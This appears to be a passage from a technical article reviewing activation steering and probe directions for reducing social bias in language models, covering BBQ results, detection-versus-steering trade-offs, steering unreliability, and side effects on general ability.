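Features did not always have the effects their labels suggested. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10%, perhaps because the model overemphasised gender, and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. A label describes when a feature is active, which is evidence of what the model encodes, but we can't infer from it what the model will do when the feature is turned up.

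Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", were more promising because they tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the second reduced the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. One would expect both features to make a model say "can't answer" more often, so the confound applies here too. In a small comparison on political questions, Anthropic found that changing the prompt was about as effective and as precise as steering.

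### The best detector is not the best steering direction

Using a probe's weights to steer assumes that the direction which best detects an attribute is also the one that best changes behaviour. The comparison of INLP and LEACE already gave a reason for doubt, since the best direction to predict gender was not the best one to delete. Sadeghi and Becker tested the same distinction for steering. They computed a whole range of directions between the two,

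$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two classes' averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to detection, which corrects for correlations between coordinates. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference in averages.

In the earlier example, the two groups have averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so the formula gives the direction $(1+\lambda,\,-0.8)$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the best probe, (1, −0.8). Steering along it would also change the second number, although the groups' averages do not differ there. At $\lambda = 9$ the direction is (10, −0.8), which is nearly parallel to the difference between the averages.

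A direction can seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured by how much each direction changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

In all six combinations, detection worked best at a small $\lambda$, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best closer to the difference in averages, where the AUC was only 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages. The best settings for detection and steering were separate in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

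The size of the penalty is less certain. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, and a direction in between did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for detection and steering. They also calculated their directions from a formula rather than training probes, and did not test social attributes. Still, the results for the control and reading probes on Llama 2 agree with theirs, so they seem right to advise checking how well a probe's direction steers before using it.

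Even steering with a difference in averages can be unreliable. Earlier research had found that steering could work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering was less reliable under two conditions that researchers can check for beforehand: when the differences between paired examples pointed in many directions, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped along the resulting vector.

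Good separation along the difference in averages suggests that a behaviour is easy to steer, but changing the direction to improve the separation doesn't necessarily improve steering. This is consistent with the finding that the best detector steers poorly. Social biases may be among the harder behaviours to steer. In *CogBias* (2026), probes detected three other families of bias almost perfectly at most layers, but were less accurate and more variable for social biases.

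### What steering costs

Most of these studies report some loss of general ability, which grows with the strength of the edit. In Mistral 7B, the strength that helped most on the BBQ validation questions lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.8%. Cui and Chen found almost no loss from their bias vectors, but their vectors for truthfulness and against flattery lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 and 21 points on average, because the automatic search had chosen very high strengths. Limiting the strength reduced the average loss to 9 points.

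Reducing one bias may change another, which MMLU doesn't measure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so steering gender may still change age bias even if the gender and age directions are at right angles. A separate forecasting method predicted many of the side effects and may help developers decide what to test.

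*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and social bias. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing worse side effects. With prompts in other languages, the intended effect often remained, but the side effects tended to get worse.

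The hiring experiment, where prompts failed and an internal edit succeeded, tested a different task, so its result need not conflict with that of Yang and colleagues. They tried to make models express a given concept, which a user can request directly in a prompt. In the hiring experiment, the model had to ignore something it had already inferred, and the instruction to do so stopped working once the prompt became more realistic.
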